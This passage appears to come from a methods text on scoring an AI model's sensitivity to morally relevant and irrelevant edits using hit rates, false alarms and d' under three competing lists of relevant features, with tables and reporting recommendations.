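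| Edit | Verdicts changed | Strict impartialist list | Common-sense list | Agreed features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 24 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Colour of the diary | 6 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Free permission | 84 | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Danger to life | 76 | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Family tie | 50 | Irrelevant | Relevant | Left out |
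| Vivid suffering | 40 | Irrelevant | Relevant | Left out |
| Acting instead of refraining | 60 | Irrelevant | Relevant | Left out |

The impartialist here is a utilitarian who counts everyone's interests equally. The common-sense list includes all three disputed features because they affect most people's verdicts. As before, a hit is a changed verdict after a relevant edit, a false alarm is a changed verdict after an irrelevant edit, and a positive $c$ means that the model tends to keep its verdict.

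| List | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict impartialist | 80% | 36% | 1.20 | −0.24 |
| Common-sense | 62% | 15% | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Agreed features only | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Some conclusions hold under all three lists. The model responds to permission and danger far more than to trivial changes, the diary's colour has no detectable effect, and option order changes many more verdicts than noise does. The overall diagnosis depends on the list, since the model changes its verdicts too readily by the impartialist list and not readily enough by the common-sense list.

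The same method shows which improvements are safe to make. The table gives $d'$ after two possible rounds of training.

| Effect of training | Strict impartialist | Common-sense | Agreed features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.88 |
| Option order changes 10 verdicts, not 24 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Family ties change 5 verdicts, not 50 | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.88 |

A developer can reduce the effect of option order without choosing between lists of morally relevant features, because the model's score rises under every list. Reducing the effect of family ties, however, is an improvement only under an impartialist's list.

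Critics can object that separate reports put off the decision, since a hospital has to install a single model however many scores it is given. They can also object that a developer can advertise whichever score is highest. Publishing the lists before the test prevents the developer from inventing a flattering list afterwards. The hospital still has to choose, but it can see exactly which moral question its choice depends on.

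The report should also include the result for each kind of edit, because a combined score depends on how many pairs of each kind the test has. If the three disputed features had only 20 pairs each and response rates stayed the same, the model's $d'$ under the impartialist list would rise from 1.20 to 1.58.
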